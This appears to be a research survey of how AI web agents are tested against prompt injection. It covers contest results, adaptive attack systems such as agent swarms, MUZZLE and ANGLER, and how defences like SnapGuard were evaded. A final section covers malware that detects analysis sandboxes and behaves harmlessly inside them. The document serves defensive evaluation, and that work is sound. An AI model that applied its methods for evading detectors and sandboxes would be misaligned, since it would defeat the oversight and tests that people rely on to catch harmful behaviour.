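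Even when fewer than 1% of submissions succeed, most teams that keep trying can eventually get through. In one version of the task, the attack also had to make the assistant leak a figure from another email. Of the teams that tried this against GPT-4o-mini, 60% got past a commercial text classifier, 32% got past a language model acting as a judge, and 17% got past all the defences at once. Averaged over all versions of the task, successful teams needed 89 submissions to beat the classifier for the first time and 506 to beat the judge, though the number varied enormously between teams.

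The second phase is the best evidence for layered defences. The organizers updated the detectors, added a blocklist for paraphrases of earlier attacks and tightened the assistant's instructions. In five weeks and about 91,000 further submissions across all versions of the task, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when every defence was switched on. The organizers made several changes at once, so it's unclear which mattered most, and the assistant had only a narrow job.

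Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from the contest on models that hadn't taken part. MetaSecAlign failed 32% of the time, compared with 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to it. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort failed 22.8% of the time, compared with at most 0.2% on older agent benchmarks. The tasks differ, so these comparisons are rough, but fixed attacks seem much harder to resist when people wrote them while trying to beat real defences.

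The security company Gray Swan runs larger contests with several AI developers and government institutes. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, counts about 60,000 policy violations in an early contest, roughly one for every 25 chats. The next contest, in late 2025, tested only indirect injections. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analyse 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. An attack succeeded only if it caused a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, also kept the agent's final answer from revealing that action.

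Some attacks succeeded against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, compared with 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest of any model. On tasks where the agent operates a screen, the setting closest to web browsing, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2%. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

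Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus. A benchmark built from attacks that succeeded against weak models may therefore be almost no use for testing a strong one.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds of the contest up to August 2026 and a three-week public bounty for injections against agents in the form companies deploy.

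### More attempts, more successes

In the 2025 contest, successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants neither ran out of attacks nor became much more efficient overall. For a few models, successes rose faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found a template that others could reuse.

A contest total combines easy and hard scenarios, so it doesn't show how many attacks any one scenario can withstand. Measuring that requires attacking the same scenario repeatedly. CAISI repeated its attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25 times for five kinds of harmful task, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the attack would have succeeded at least once in virtually every case. In about a fifth of cases, the agent evidently resisted the same text every time.

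The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a longer series from a Gray Swan benchmark. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate would give 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The first estimate is close but the second is far too high, so extrapolating from a single-attempt rate works for a casual attacker but exaggerates the success of a persistent one who doesn't find anything new.

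Some developers now publish figures of this kind in system cards, the documents describing their tests of a model. VentureBeat quotes the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports that a single attempt to divert the model succeeded 17.8% of the time when it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. The same model can evidently be very safe in one setting and quite easy to divert in another, and it did badly in the setting that most resembles a browser.

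### The newest models

Attack success rates have fallen a long way since then. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest rate yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from the Gray Swan contests succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. However, this is another fixed test, because it replays attacks that people wrote against other models.

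Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, therefore built a stronger attacker. It consists of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and a ranking of the best attempts so far. Each agent can query the target up to 20 times, and the agents get partial credit for near misses, such as triggering the right tool with the wrong details. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the attack succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within the full 320. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target were 66 and 90. The success rate against Argon was still rising at the 320-query limit.

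Results depended heavily on the attacker's strength. Swarms built from the smaller Flash models broke Argon in at most about 1% of scenarios within 150 queries, so a tester using only those models would have concluded that Argon was practically immune. Starting with no stored strategies, an Argon swarm broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios within 150 queries, and in 95% when it could save what had worked and reuse it in later scenarios. An attacker with many potential victims can likewise reuse what worked on earlier ones.

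These figures measure how often a model follows instructions from the wrong source, not how often it causes harm. The swarm's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, and a model might well refuse a harmful instruction in the same position. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the protections that Google places around its models. In a separate test they left those protections on, used AgentDojo's malicious goals, and sent a swarm based on a weaker model against Gemini 3.6 Flash. The swarm broke 6 of 80 scenarios (7.5%) in 25 queries. The attacker, the budget and the goals all changed along with the protections, so the test can't show how much the protections contributed. Still, 7.5% is probably closer to the success rate a moderately equipped attacker would have against a finished product of that generation.

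### Whether real attackers could do as much

Most real attackers have less information than these did. Zhan and colleagues had the models' weights. Participants in the 2025 Gray Swan contest saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. The rates are less clearly an upper bound when it comes to skill, because the average includes beginners' attempts and someone outside the contest may have a better attack than anyone in it.

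Knowing less about the target reduced attackers' success only modestly in these experiments. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked. Kurakin and colleagues found that hiding the target's reasoning from a Flash 3.8 swarm lowered its success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash from 39% to 27%.

Getting enough tries is a more serious difficulty for a real attacker. Someone who plants an instruction in a product review usually can't see why an agent ignored it, or whether an agent read it at all. But anyone can subscribe to many web agents, so he can practise on his own account, against the same model and safeguards, and publish the text only when it works. The developer may notice the practice runs and close the account, and a text that works in one session may fail in another. Even so, CAISI's attacks carried over to new tasks, and when Dziemian and colleagues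 reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had beaten, at least half worked again.

The two contests offered total prizes of $20,000 and $40,000. Those sums probably attract more effort from attackers than most websites ever will, but they are small compared with what a thief could gain from an agent with access to many people's email or payments.

These objections matter much less to a company's claim that its agent is robust than to a forecast of how many users will suffer an attack next month. The forecast depends on how hard real attackers try, and those seen so far may not try nearly as hard as contestants do. The robustness claim is about what happens when someone does try. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues for contests on the ground that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to their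 targets. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* similarly argues for testing with the strongest attacks available, since weak ones reveal little about how susceptible a system is.

No developer can test every attack, and Google DeepMind (2025) accepts that no model is completely immune. Its stated aim, a reasonable one, is to make attacks take more effort and resources. Checking progress towards that aim requires a measure of how much an attack takes. The finding that Gemini 4 Argon held out in 66 of 100 scenarios against 320 queries from a swarm of its own copies provides such a measure, which a success rate on fixed attacks does not. A later test with a better attacker can show whether attacks have become harder or easier.

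## Attack pages rewritten until the agent's defence fails

Most of those re-tests delivered hostile text by email or through an office tool. An attacker who controls a web page has more options, because he also decides how the page looks and where its buttons lead. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* tests 11 defences against such an attacker. Its benchmark, AdaptiveVPI (November 2026), redesigns a hostile page until the agent's defence fails or the attempts run out.

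### One pop-up, ten tries

Each attack is a pop-up with an ordinary-looking notice, such as a check that the visitor is human, a request to sign in again, or an offer of notifications. Nothing visible reveals the attacker's goal, because the button's harmful link is in the page's code and doesn't appear in a screenshot. Clicking the button downloads a file, opens a fake sign-in form, or opens a page that asks for permissions. Combining six pop-ups, three harmful outcomes and ten sites gives 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent. The browser-use agent gets a screenshot and a numbered list of clickable elements. The computer-use agent gets only the screenshot and clicks at coordinates.

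The researchers first ran every page with its default design, as a fixed attack. A language model then rewrote each page separately for each defence. It had information about how the defence worked, but not its code or weights, and it received the defence's output after each failure. It could change the pop-up's title, text and button label, and choose from a few backgrounds. The user's task, the link and the harmful outcome stayed the same. The model had at most ten tries per page, counting the default design. The researchers ran the best version three more times and reported only those runs, so a lucky success during the search didn't count.

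AdaptiveVPI measures how far each attack gets before the defence steps in:

- Diversion means that the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- Engagement means that it clicks or types something there.
- Compromise means that it requests the file, types into the sign-in form or grants the permission.

Diversion and engagement leave out downloads, which need no attacker's page, and cover only the other two outcomes. Compromise covers all three, so it can be higher than engagement. With no defence and the default pages, the browser-use agent's rates were 100% for diversion, 84.7% for engagement and 89.3% for compromise. The compromise measure slightly favours the attacker, because it counts any text typed into the sign-in form, whether or not it is the user's password.

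### The defences that had seemed to work

The adaptive attack reached an average compromise rate of about 92% for both agents. That sounds like a collapse, but the undefended agents already stood at 89.3% and 92.0% on the fixed pages, and most of the defences had never worked on those pages. Averaging the published rates across all the defences gives about 81% and 78% for the fixed pages, so rewriting added roughly 11 and 14 points. Most of that rise comes from the few defences that had been stopping attacks:

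| Defence | Browser-use agent, fixed | Browser-use agent, adaptive | Computer-use agent, fixed | Computer-use agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-context defence | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |

SnapGuard fell furthest, and the reason is instructive. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, started from the observation that injected content tends to make a screenshot smoother. For every pixel, their program measures how sharply the brightness changes, $\lVert\nabla x_{i,j}\rVert$, and computes the variance of those values over the whole image:

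$$\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla x_{i,j}\rVert^2\big] - \big(\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla x_{i,j}\rVert\big]\big)^2$$

A low $\phi$ means the image is plain and raises an alarm. A separate check searches the screenshot's text for phrases that urge an action. In tests on eight existing attacks, Du and colleagues reported an F1 score of 0.75 out of a maximum of 1. The score accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms.

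On AdaptiveVPI's fixed pages, nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from the smoothness check. Bare sign-in pages and plain borders around the screenshots had set it off, and an attacker can freely change both. In one run, the attacker learned that its page had scored 2,349 against a threshold of 4,450, so it put a picture of the real website behind the form, and the alarm stopped. The 15.9% rate therefore depended largely on how the test pages happened to look.

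DeAction checks each action the agent proposes against the user's task. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) reported in *When Actions Go Off-Task* that it cut attack success by over 90% on an existing benchmark. DeAction caught many of AdaptiveVPI's fixed pop-ups for notifications and browser extensions, because they were unrelated to the user's task of finding a cheap television. The attacker then reworded the pop-ups so that accepting them seemed to help with the search.

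AdaptiveVPI probably underestimates DeAction. It used a guard model with 8 billion parameters, whereas Ning and colleagues had tested larger ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also ended each run at the first blocked action, although DeAction is designed to explain the problem to the agent and let it try again. But this version of DeAction gave the browser-use agent only modest protection, and it interrupted that agent in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

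*In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (2025) adds worked examples to the agent's prompt that show an agent considering the risks on a page before planning its next action. The examples led the computer-use agent to dismiss similar pop-ups but didn't help the browser-use agent. After the attacker rewrote the pages, this defence still limited the computer-use agent's compromise rate to 46.7% on the sign-in pages, because its examples include refusing to enter a password. DeAction also limited the browser-use agent's compromise rate to 43.3% on the permission pages. The attacker could change the pop-up's look and wording, but in both cases the remaining protection concerned the harmful act itself, which had to stay the same.

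### A detector that failed before anyone adapted

WARD-2B, a small model trained to recognize hostile pages, protected both agents from every pop-up tested from VPI-Bench, an older benchmark whose pop-ups state the harmful task openly. On AdaptiveVPI's fixed pages, where the notice hides its purpose, the two agents were compromised 87.0% and 91.5% of the time, and rewriting the pages added only about 5 percentage points. A second set of fixed attacks was enough to reveal this weakness, which VPI-Bench had missed because its attacks had too little variety.

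The researchers then retrained WARD-2B on AdaptiveVPI's attack pages, and compromise fell to 0% for both agents. But they compare this result with the earlier rates for the fixed pages, so the retrained detector apparently never faced a new round of rewriting. SnapGuard had also done well in this kind of test. False alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent, and the higher rate would make an agent of little use on the web. The detector seems to have learned to recognize pop-ups more than attacks.

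### How far the result reaches

Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, served as the agent, the attacker and DeAction's guard in these tests. A better attacker would presumably have succeeded more often in ten tries, though a better agent might have ignored the pop-ups even without the guard.

The researchers also tested the pages that had succeeded against Qwen in at least two of three runs, unchanged, on two more open models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse Glimmer 30B. Average compromise rates were between 84% and 95%. This is expected for a detector like SnapGuard, which checks only the screenshot and so gives the same result whichever model is browsing. But the two models were usually compromised about as often on these pages with no defence at all, so the transfer mostly shows that all three open models are vulnerable to such pop-ups.

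Newer commercial models may not share this weakness. In another adaptive test, published in October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol clicked on injected elements in only 1.9% and 4.1% of runs. That test used different pop-ups, so it doesn't prove that the two models would resist AdaptiveVPI's, but it is a good reason not to treat 92% as a forecast for current products.

### A much smaller gain in ANGLER

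*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) runs that test on its own benchmark, REEF, which has nine working imitations of sites such as GitHub, Walmart and YouTube, with 326 harmful goals. An attack counts as successful only if the site's state shows the harmful change at the end of the run. Hostile text can appear in ordinary page content, a pop-up, a warning banner or an advertisement, or be added to the user's instruction.

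The attacker, ANGLER, first tries many combinations of task and attack, then builds on earlier attempts, especially near misses in which the agent did the harmful thing but the effect was gone by the end. If the agent never saw the injected element in an earlier attempt, ANGLER changes the element's position or timing. If the agent saw it but didn't click, ANGLER changes the wording or appearance, and if the agent clicked but didn't finish, ANGLER rewrites the instructions on the next page. The comparison attacker picks valid attacks at random. Each attacker had 100 attempts per site against each of eight models.

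Adaptation raised the average attack success rate from 15.24% to 20.36%. GPT-4o's rate rose most, from 25.4% to 41.2%, while Qwen3.7-Flash's went from 16.4% to 17.0%. The overall gain is unlikely to be chance, since the rate rose for all eight models and there were 7,200 attempts each with and without adaptation, but some of the individual gains could be. For Qwen3-VL, Huang and colleagues report 11.6% without adaptation and 14.6% with it. Two repeats of the adaptive attack gave 12.1% and 11.0%, so the gain averaged over all three runs is about one point. They also tested versions of ANGLER with parts removed, which scored between 10.3% and 12.0% on this model. Because the complete attacker scored 11.0% in one repeat, these results are weak evidence of which parts matter.

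The breakdown by type of attack matters more for web agents. Text added to the user's instruction succeeded in 32.5% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Sol and 39.8% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. Text on the page succeeded in at most 0.5% and 2.3%, respectively. Nearly all the successes against these two models therefore depended on adding text to the user's instruction, which someone who controls only a web page can't do. The rates also imply that about a third of ANGLER's attempts on these models used this type of attack. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the random attacker used it. If it did so less often, part of ANGLER's gain came from choosing this type more often rather than from writing better attacks.

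### Why adaptation gained less there

Several design differences could explain why ANGLER gained about 5 points while AdaptiveVPI gained up to 65. The explanations below are interpretation, since nobody has varied these differences one at a time.

Probably most important, ANGLER attacked the agents as they were, with no particular defence whose threshold it could learn to evade. Three of AdaptiveVPI's detectors created a similar situation because they never raised an alarm on the fixed pages. With those detectors in place, rewriting raised compromise by only 4 to 7 points. The similarity to ANGLER's 5 points may be partly accidental, because an agent that already fails 90% of the time has little room to get worse.

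The limits on what the attacker may change also differ. AdaptiveVPI's are tight, with at most 40 words of pop-up text, but the text never has to mention the harmful goal. ANGLER can change wording, colours, fonts and timing but must keep a prescribed instruction for the harmful goal in the text, so a model trained to notice injections always has that instruction to detect. About two thirds of REEF's goals also need at least seven actions, whereas a single click completes AdaptiveVPI's download.

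The tests also differ in how they allocate attempts and count successes. AdaptiveVPI makes up to ten attempts on one page with one aim, and reports how well the best version works. ANGLER has to spread its 100 attempts across many tasks, and reports the share of all attempts that succeeded, including the early exploratory ones. Those early attempts don't explain much of the difference in results, since the published totals imply a success rate of about 21% even in the second half of the search. Spreading the attempts probably matters more, because a real attacker with one target would keep working on whatever had nearly succeeded.

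ANGLER's attacking model was also small, with 9 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's swarms had much less success against Gemini 4 Argon when they ran on weaker models, so the low attack success rates against the newest agents in REEF may be partly due to a weak attacker.

### An attacker that chooses where to write

An attacker on a real site has to decide what hostile text to write and where to put it. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) automates both decisions. The system runs inside The Zoo, a closed network of websites that an agent can move between, including a forum, a marketplace and a code-hosting site.

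MUZZLE first lets the agent do a harmless task and records everything it reads. It uses this record to rank the places where an ordinary user could leave text that the agent would see. It also has the agent carry out the harmful goal as a normal task, to learn which steps are needed. Next it puts a placeholder in the top-ranked place and checks where it appears in the model's input. It rewrites the hostile text against that one recorded input until the model starts to deviate, and only then runs the whole attack. If the agent read the text and ignored it, MUZZLE rewrites the text. If the agent saw only part of the text or none of it, MUZZLE tries another place.

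The system found 44 attacks that achieved their harmful goal, across four applications. In three of them, text on one site led the agent to do damage on another. In one scenario, an agent browsing second-hand listings logged into a separate database and deleted a table of orders.

In 55 runs against GPT-4o, refining the attack after the first full attempt doubled the number of runs in which the agent completed the attacker's goal, from 9 to 18. The number in which the agent took up the goal rose only from 40 to 43. The first attempt was already tailored, so these figures don't compare adaptive attacks with fixed ones.

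Syros and colleagues made that comparison separately, using the fixed template from the WASP benchmark. MUZZLE's attacks succeeded in 86.7% of runs and the template's in 20%. The gap probably overstates MUZZLE's advantage, because the researchers chose goals that MUZZLE had already achieved. They left out, for instance, a goal on the code-hosting site that it had not achieved in any of five runs with this agent.

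None of the agents in these tests had a dedicated defence against injections. Syros and colleagues later ran nine existing detectors over pages containing MUZZLE's texts. One caught 90% of them but also flagged 98% of clean pages, and none of the others caught more than a third.

### The same model in different software

*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in six versions of open-source agent frameworks, using 505 fixed attacks on controlled pages. Each attack was paired with a harmless task that required the same clicks and typing. If an agent failed at both, the researchers attributed the failed attack to lack of skill and excluded it. This avoids the problem with GPT-4o's failures on real sites, where lack of skill looked like safety.

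GPT-4o resisted 83.8% of the attacks it could have carried out in the Agent-E framework, but only 42.9% in Skyvern 2.0. Across all seven models, Skyvern 2.0 was more capable but less safe. It could do 85% of the tasks and resisted 58% of attacks, while Agent-E could do 61% and resisted 80%. Some attack pages contained no hostile text, only something like a credit card field in a form for choosing courses. These pages often worked about as well as pages with explicit instructions, which is consistent with WARD-2B's failure on pop-ups that hide their purpose.

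Agent-E was safer than Browser Use in Wu and colleagues' fixed tests, but that result may not hold against an adaptive attacker. With GPT-4o as the model in both frameworks, MUZZLE completed its goals on the code-hosting site in 7 of 15 runs against Agent-E and 3 of 15 against Browser Use. With so few runs, chance could explain the reversal, but Agent-E's design is also a plausible cause. Agent-E extracts only the parts of a page that seem relevant to the task, and this step stopped 79% of the attacks that came from a page. Its planner stopped only 11% of those that got through. MUZZLE is designed to write where the agent is going to read, so its attacks would tend to get past the extraction step and reach the planner.

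Agent-E's planner normally works from another component's summary. When Wu and colleagues also gave it the user's original request, the share of attacks the planner stopped rose from 19% to 44% in a sample of 100 tasks. They tested this change only with fixed attacks.

### Adaptation without the live web

All of these experiments took place in closed environments. AdaptiveVPI's are about as far from the live web as a test can get, because the site behind each pop-up is a still picture. Even so, revising the attack there raised the browser-use agent's compromise rate under SnapGuard by 65 points, with the same sites, user tasks, agent and harmful outcomes. The low rate on the fixed pages was misleading because nobody had revised the attack, and running those pages on live sites would not have corrected that. Reassuring sandbox scores are therefore partly a result of fixed attacks rather than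 of replay.

A closed environment makes adaptation easier because the attacker can see exactly what set off an alarm and doesn't have to insert hostile text into real sites. It is also fairly quick, as one typical successful MUZZLE run took about 15 minutes, including preparation.

But an attacker that adapts its pages in a sandbox also fits them to the sandbox's limitations. In AdaptiveVPI, the links and search box behind the pop-up are only part of an image, and the pop-up has a single button, so an agent trying to continue its task has little else to click. On the real site, the agent could often close the pop-up or work around it, so an attack page that succeeds nine times out of ten in the test might do considerably worse.

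## Malware that behaves well inside analysis sandboxes

A pop-up tuned to one sandbox may do worse on the live web, but it doesn't check where it is running. Malware often looks for signs of a sandbox and behaves harmlessly when it finds them, and has done so for more than twenty years. Security researchers have measured how often this happens and what it takes to prevent it, and their results show what can go wrong when the thing being tested can react to the test.

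### Why analysts run suspect programs

Reading a program's code reveals little if its author has compressed or scrambled it. Analysts therefore run the program in a sandbox and record which files it changes, which servers it contacts and which operating system functions it calls. Doing this by hand is too slow to keep up with new malware. *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (2018), a survey, cites a McAfee figure of more than 600,000 new samples a day. Most automated sandboxes handle this volume by running each sample briefly on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that is easy to reset.

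In *Does Every Second Count?*, Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) measured how long sandboxes run a program. They submitted a harmless program that contacted their server every ten seconds. It reached 32 sandboxes, all of which ran it for between 30 seconds and four minutes.

Malware can look for several signs that it is running in an analysis sandbox. A virtual machine, for example, differs slightly from a physical one in how its processor responds, how long operations take and what traces the virtualization software leaves. Joanna Rutkowska's Red Pill, published in 2004, could detect a virtual machine with little more than a single processor instruction.

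Malware can also wait until the sandbox's time limit has probably passed. Some sandboxes respond by shortening any pause the program requests. McAfee's *Evolution of Malware Sandbox Evasion Tactics* describes malware that instead delayed itself by running a large number of pointless operations, which some sandboxes handled badly.

Other malware stays inactive until it detects signs of a human user. ISACA's *Evasive Malware Tricks* describes malicious code that ran only when the user closed a document, which an unattended sandbox might never do. It also describes a program that looked for recently opened documents, since a machine without any has probably never had a user.

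### Hiding the sandbox

The most direct countermeasure is to remove the signs that malware uses to recognize a sandbox. Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues, in *Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware* (2010), call this an uphill battle. One popular virtualization product left its name in more than 300 places on a typical Windows installation, and a simulated processor can't match the timing of a real one in every respect.

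Ether, a sandbox designed to be undetectable, runs most instructions on the real processor, but it becomes very slow when it monitors a program in detail. Compressing one small file took Balzarotti and colleagues about 4 seconds in Anubis, their own sandbox, and 77 seconds in Ether. *Reducing Malware Analysis Overhead with Coverings* (2021) proposes hiding only the traces that a sample is likely to check, which saves effort but depends on predicting the checks correctly.

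Attackers can also study the sandboxes, because many analysis services accept files from anyone. For *SandPrint* (2016), Yokoyama and colleagues submitted a program that reported back on its surroundings, and they identified 76 distinct sandboxes. An attacker can do the same and then write malware that checks for the sandboxes it found.

### Comparing runs

Analysts can run a program in two places and look for differences in its behavior, instead of hiding the sandbox. This is hard because programs often behave differently from one run to the next for innocent reasons, such as the time of day, a random file name or a server's reply.

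Balzarotti and colleagues dealt with this by recording everything the operating system returned to the program on a reference machine. They then ran the program in their sandbox and replayed the same responses. If it still behaved differently, it was probably reacting to something about the processor or the timing.

They tested ten malware samples known to contain no checks for virtual machines. Five behaved differently when rerun in the sandbox without the recorded answers, but all ten behaved the same with them. The method also caught all ten samples chosen because they contained such checks, and it slowed the analysis by only about 1%. Ten samples is a small test, though. A method that misses a quarter of evasive malware would still catch all ten about one time in 18. The reference machine was also virtual, so malware that recognized both environments could have behaved harmlessly in both.

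Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti (2011) compared each sample's behavior across several sandboxes, running it more than once in each to separate random variation from evasion. This takes more computing time and still misses a sample that detects every sandbox, because that sample behaves the same way in all of them.

### Real hardware as the reference

*BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) therefore used ordinary physical computers with no monitoring software as the reference. It ran each sample at the same time on one of these computers and in three sandboxes of different designs, including Ether, then compared the network traffic and the lasting changes to the disk.

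For each sandbox $i$, they calculated a distance $d_i$ from the behaviour on real hardware, where 0 means identical and 1 means nothing in common. With three sandboxes, the overall score is

$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\left(d_1^2 + d_2^2 + d_3^2\right)}$$

Kirat and colleagues counted a sample as evasive if $D$ exceeded 0.84. On 230 samples they had classified by hand, this threshold produced no false alarms but caught only 40.2% of the evasive ones. One possible reason is that the threshold misses malware that recognizes only one product. Under the formula, a sample that does nothing in one sandbox but behaves normally in the other two has a $D$ of about 0.58.

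They then tested 110,005 samples collected over four months from July 2013 and flagged 5,835, or 5.3%, as evasive. Of these, 2,530 made lasting changes on real hardware but not in any of the three sandboxes, and 4,562 evaded Ether, the supposedly undetectable sandbox. If the method again caught only 40.2% of evasive samples, the true number would be about 14,500, or 13%. That estimate is rough because the hand-classified set was small and the larger set was not a random sample of malware.

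Analysts who run malware on real hardware must restore a clean disk after every run, and a physical computer's identifying details are harder to change than a virtual machine's. Monitoring software would reveal the test to the malware, so analysts go without it and see what the malware leaves behind but not how it got there. Real hardware also doesn't help expose malware that waits for the time limit to pass or for a person to appear.

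### A machine that nobody has used

*Spotless Sandboxes* (Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues, 2017) showed that a technically perfect sandbox could still be easy to recognize. Computers accumulate log entries, leftover files and browsing records, but sandboxes lose these traces because they return to a clean state after every run.

The researchers collected counts of such traces from 270 real users' machines and from sandboxes belonging to 16 vendors. They trained a set of simple decision rules on half of the sandbox data, along with data from freshly installed systems and some of the users' machines. On 49 other sandbox records and 49 other users' machines, the rules were right 92.86% of the time, mistaking two sandboxes for real machines and five real machines for sandboxes. An attacker using them would therefore have lost about a tenth of the intended victims, which may be acceptable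 in exchange for staying hidden.

Correcting a few of the traces would not have helped much. Miramirkhani and colleagues repeatedly removed the most useful trace and retrained the rules, and accuracy stayed above 90% even with 20 traces gone. But about half of the sandbox records came from a single search engine, and the random split probably put records from the same vendors in both the training and test sets. The rules might do worse against an unfamiliar sandbox.

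Miramirkhani and colleagues suggest two remedies. An analyst can copy a real person's computer, but must then remove the private information without removing the signs of use, and the copy goes out of date. Or software can imitate months of browsing and installing programs, though it's unclear how convincing the result would be.

### Watching for longer, or forcing the code to run

Longer runs may do little to expose malware that waits. Küchler and colleagues ran 100,000 samples for up to 15 minutes and found that 98% of the code that ran at all did so in the first two minutes. Ordinary requests to pause markedly affected only about 3% of samples. A newer study of more than 110,000 samples, summarized in AlphaGalileo's *Optimizing Sandbox Execution Time to Improve Cyber Threat Intelligence Collection*, found that the first three minutes yielded over 90% of the useful information.

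These figures cover only what happened during each run, so a 15-minute run misses the activity of a program that waits an hour before acting. Küchler and colleagues estimate that only 10% to 40% of a typical sample's code ran, and they can't rule out that some samples recognized the sandbox and behaved harmlessly. The right length for a run also depends on what the analyst wants to know. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Rossow and colleagues that ran malware for an hour and found that only 23.6% of the network addresses it contacted appeared in the first five minutes.

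Analysts can also force hidden code to run by using software that makes a program follow both branches at each decision point. This can reveal behaviour that no ordinary run would trigger, but the number of routes multiplies quickly. Twenty independent yes-or-no choices allow about a million combinations, some of which could never occur in a normal run. Küchler and colleagues consider such methods too slow for analysis services.

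Giving malware false answers to known sandbox checks takes fewer resources. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, built a tool that recognizes 53 documented evasive techniques and counters many of them so the malware keeps running. Programs took more than twice as long to run on average under this tool, and it can't counter a check that nobody has documented.

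### How much malware evades analysis

Maffia and colleagues used their tool on 183,340 programs, including 20,000 malware samples from each year between 2016 and 2020. They also tested whether each of the ten most common techniques served to evade analysis, by running samples with and without the false answer and comparing the results.

The four most common techniques were usually not used for evasion. In about 92% of cases, the program behaved the same whatever the check found, so the researchers left these four out of their totals. For three common checks for a debugger, a tool that analysts use to pause and inspect a running program, behaviour stayed the same in only 4% of cases. Counting checks without comparing behaviour in this way would have greatly exaggerated evasion.

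Earlier estimates are much lower, mainly because they measured different things. According to Balzarotti and colleagues, one study found that about 4% of malware behaved differently inside a virtual machine. This appears to be the 2008 study by Chen and colleagues, which also gave the first classification of evasion techniques.

| Programs | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malware, about 2008 | Different behaviour in a virtual machine | About 4% |
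| Anubis database, before 2010 | Known checks for Anubis, or packaging known to detect or fail in its emulator | Under 1% |
| Selected malware, 2013 | Behaviour far from that on real hardware | 5.3% |
| Malware, 2016 | At least one documented technique | 32.0% |
| Malware, 2020 | At least one documented technique | 40.4% |
| Harmless programs | At least one documented technique | 8.4% |

The last three rows are the best evidence of a trend because they come from the same study. They show a rise from 32.0% to 40.4%, with a dip to 29.8% in 2018. The jump from 5.3% to 32.0% is not a trend because the two figures measure different things, and a program can contain a check without successfully hiding anything.

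The difference between these measures matters to anyone who treats a run without malicious behavior as a sign that a file is safe. Suppose half of the files sent to a sandbox are malicious, and every harmless file looks harmless. If 5% of the malicious files also look harmless, they make up about 5% of all the files that look harmless. If 40% do, they make up about 29%.

*When Malware Changed Its Mind* (USENIX Enigma, 2023) describes a study of data from 5.6 million real computers, which found that malware behaved differently on different machines and at different times. Even a sandbox that perfectly copied one machine would show only what the malware did on that machine.

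### A contest that neither side has won

Analysts found an answer to each kind of evasion, but most answers were resource-intensive or left another sign that malware could use to detect the sandbox. The 2018 survey concludes that new ways of recognizing a sandbox easily defeat existing defences. Sandboxes are still useful, however. Under Maffia and colleagues' countermeasures, more than 98% of the malware in the 2020 sample that started showed substantial activity.

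Malware checks for virtual machines became less common between 2016 and 2020, while checks for debuggers increased. The decline is the clearest case of attackers cutting back on an evasion technique, and it seems to have had little to do with better sandboxes. Maffia and colleagues suggest that so many businesses now use virtual machines that malware refusing to run on them would miss valuable victims. Checking for a sign of a sandbox helps attackers only while real targets don't show the same sign.

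Malware sandboxes are also better at showing that a program is malicious than at showing that it is safe. An analyst can flag a program as malicious after seeing one clearly harmful act, even if much of its other behavior stays hidden, but showing that it is safe requires knowing that nothing important stayed hidden. A low attack success rate for a web agent is a claim of safety, so it is the kind of conclusion that malware sandboxes support poorly.

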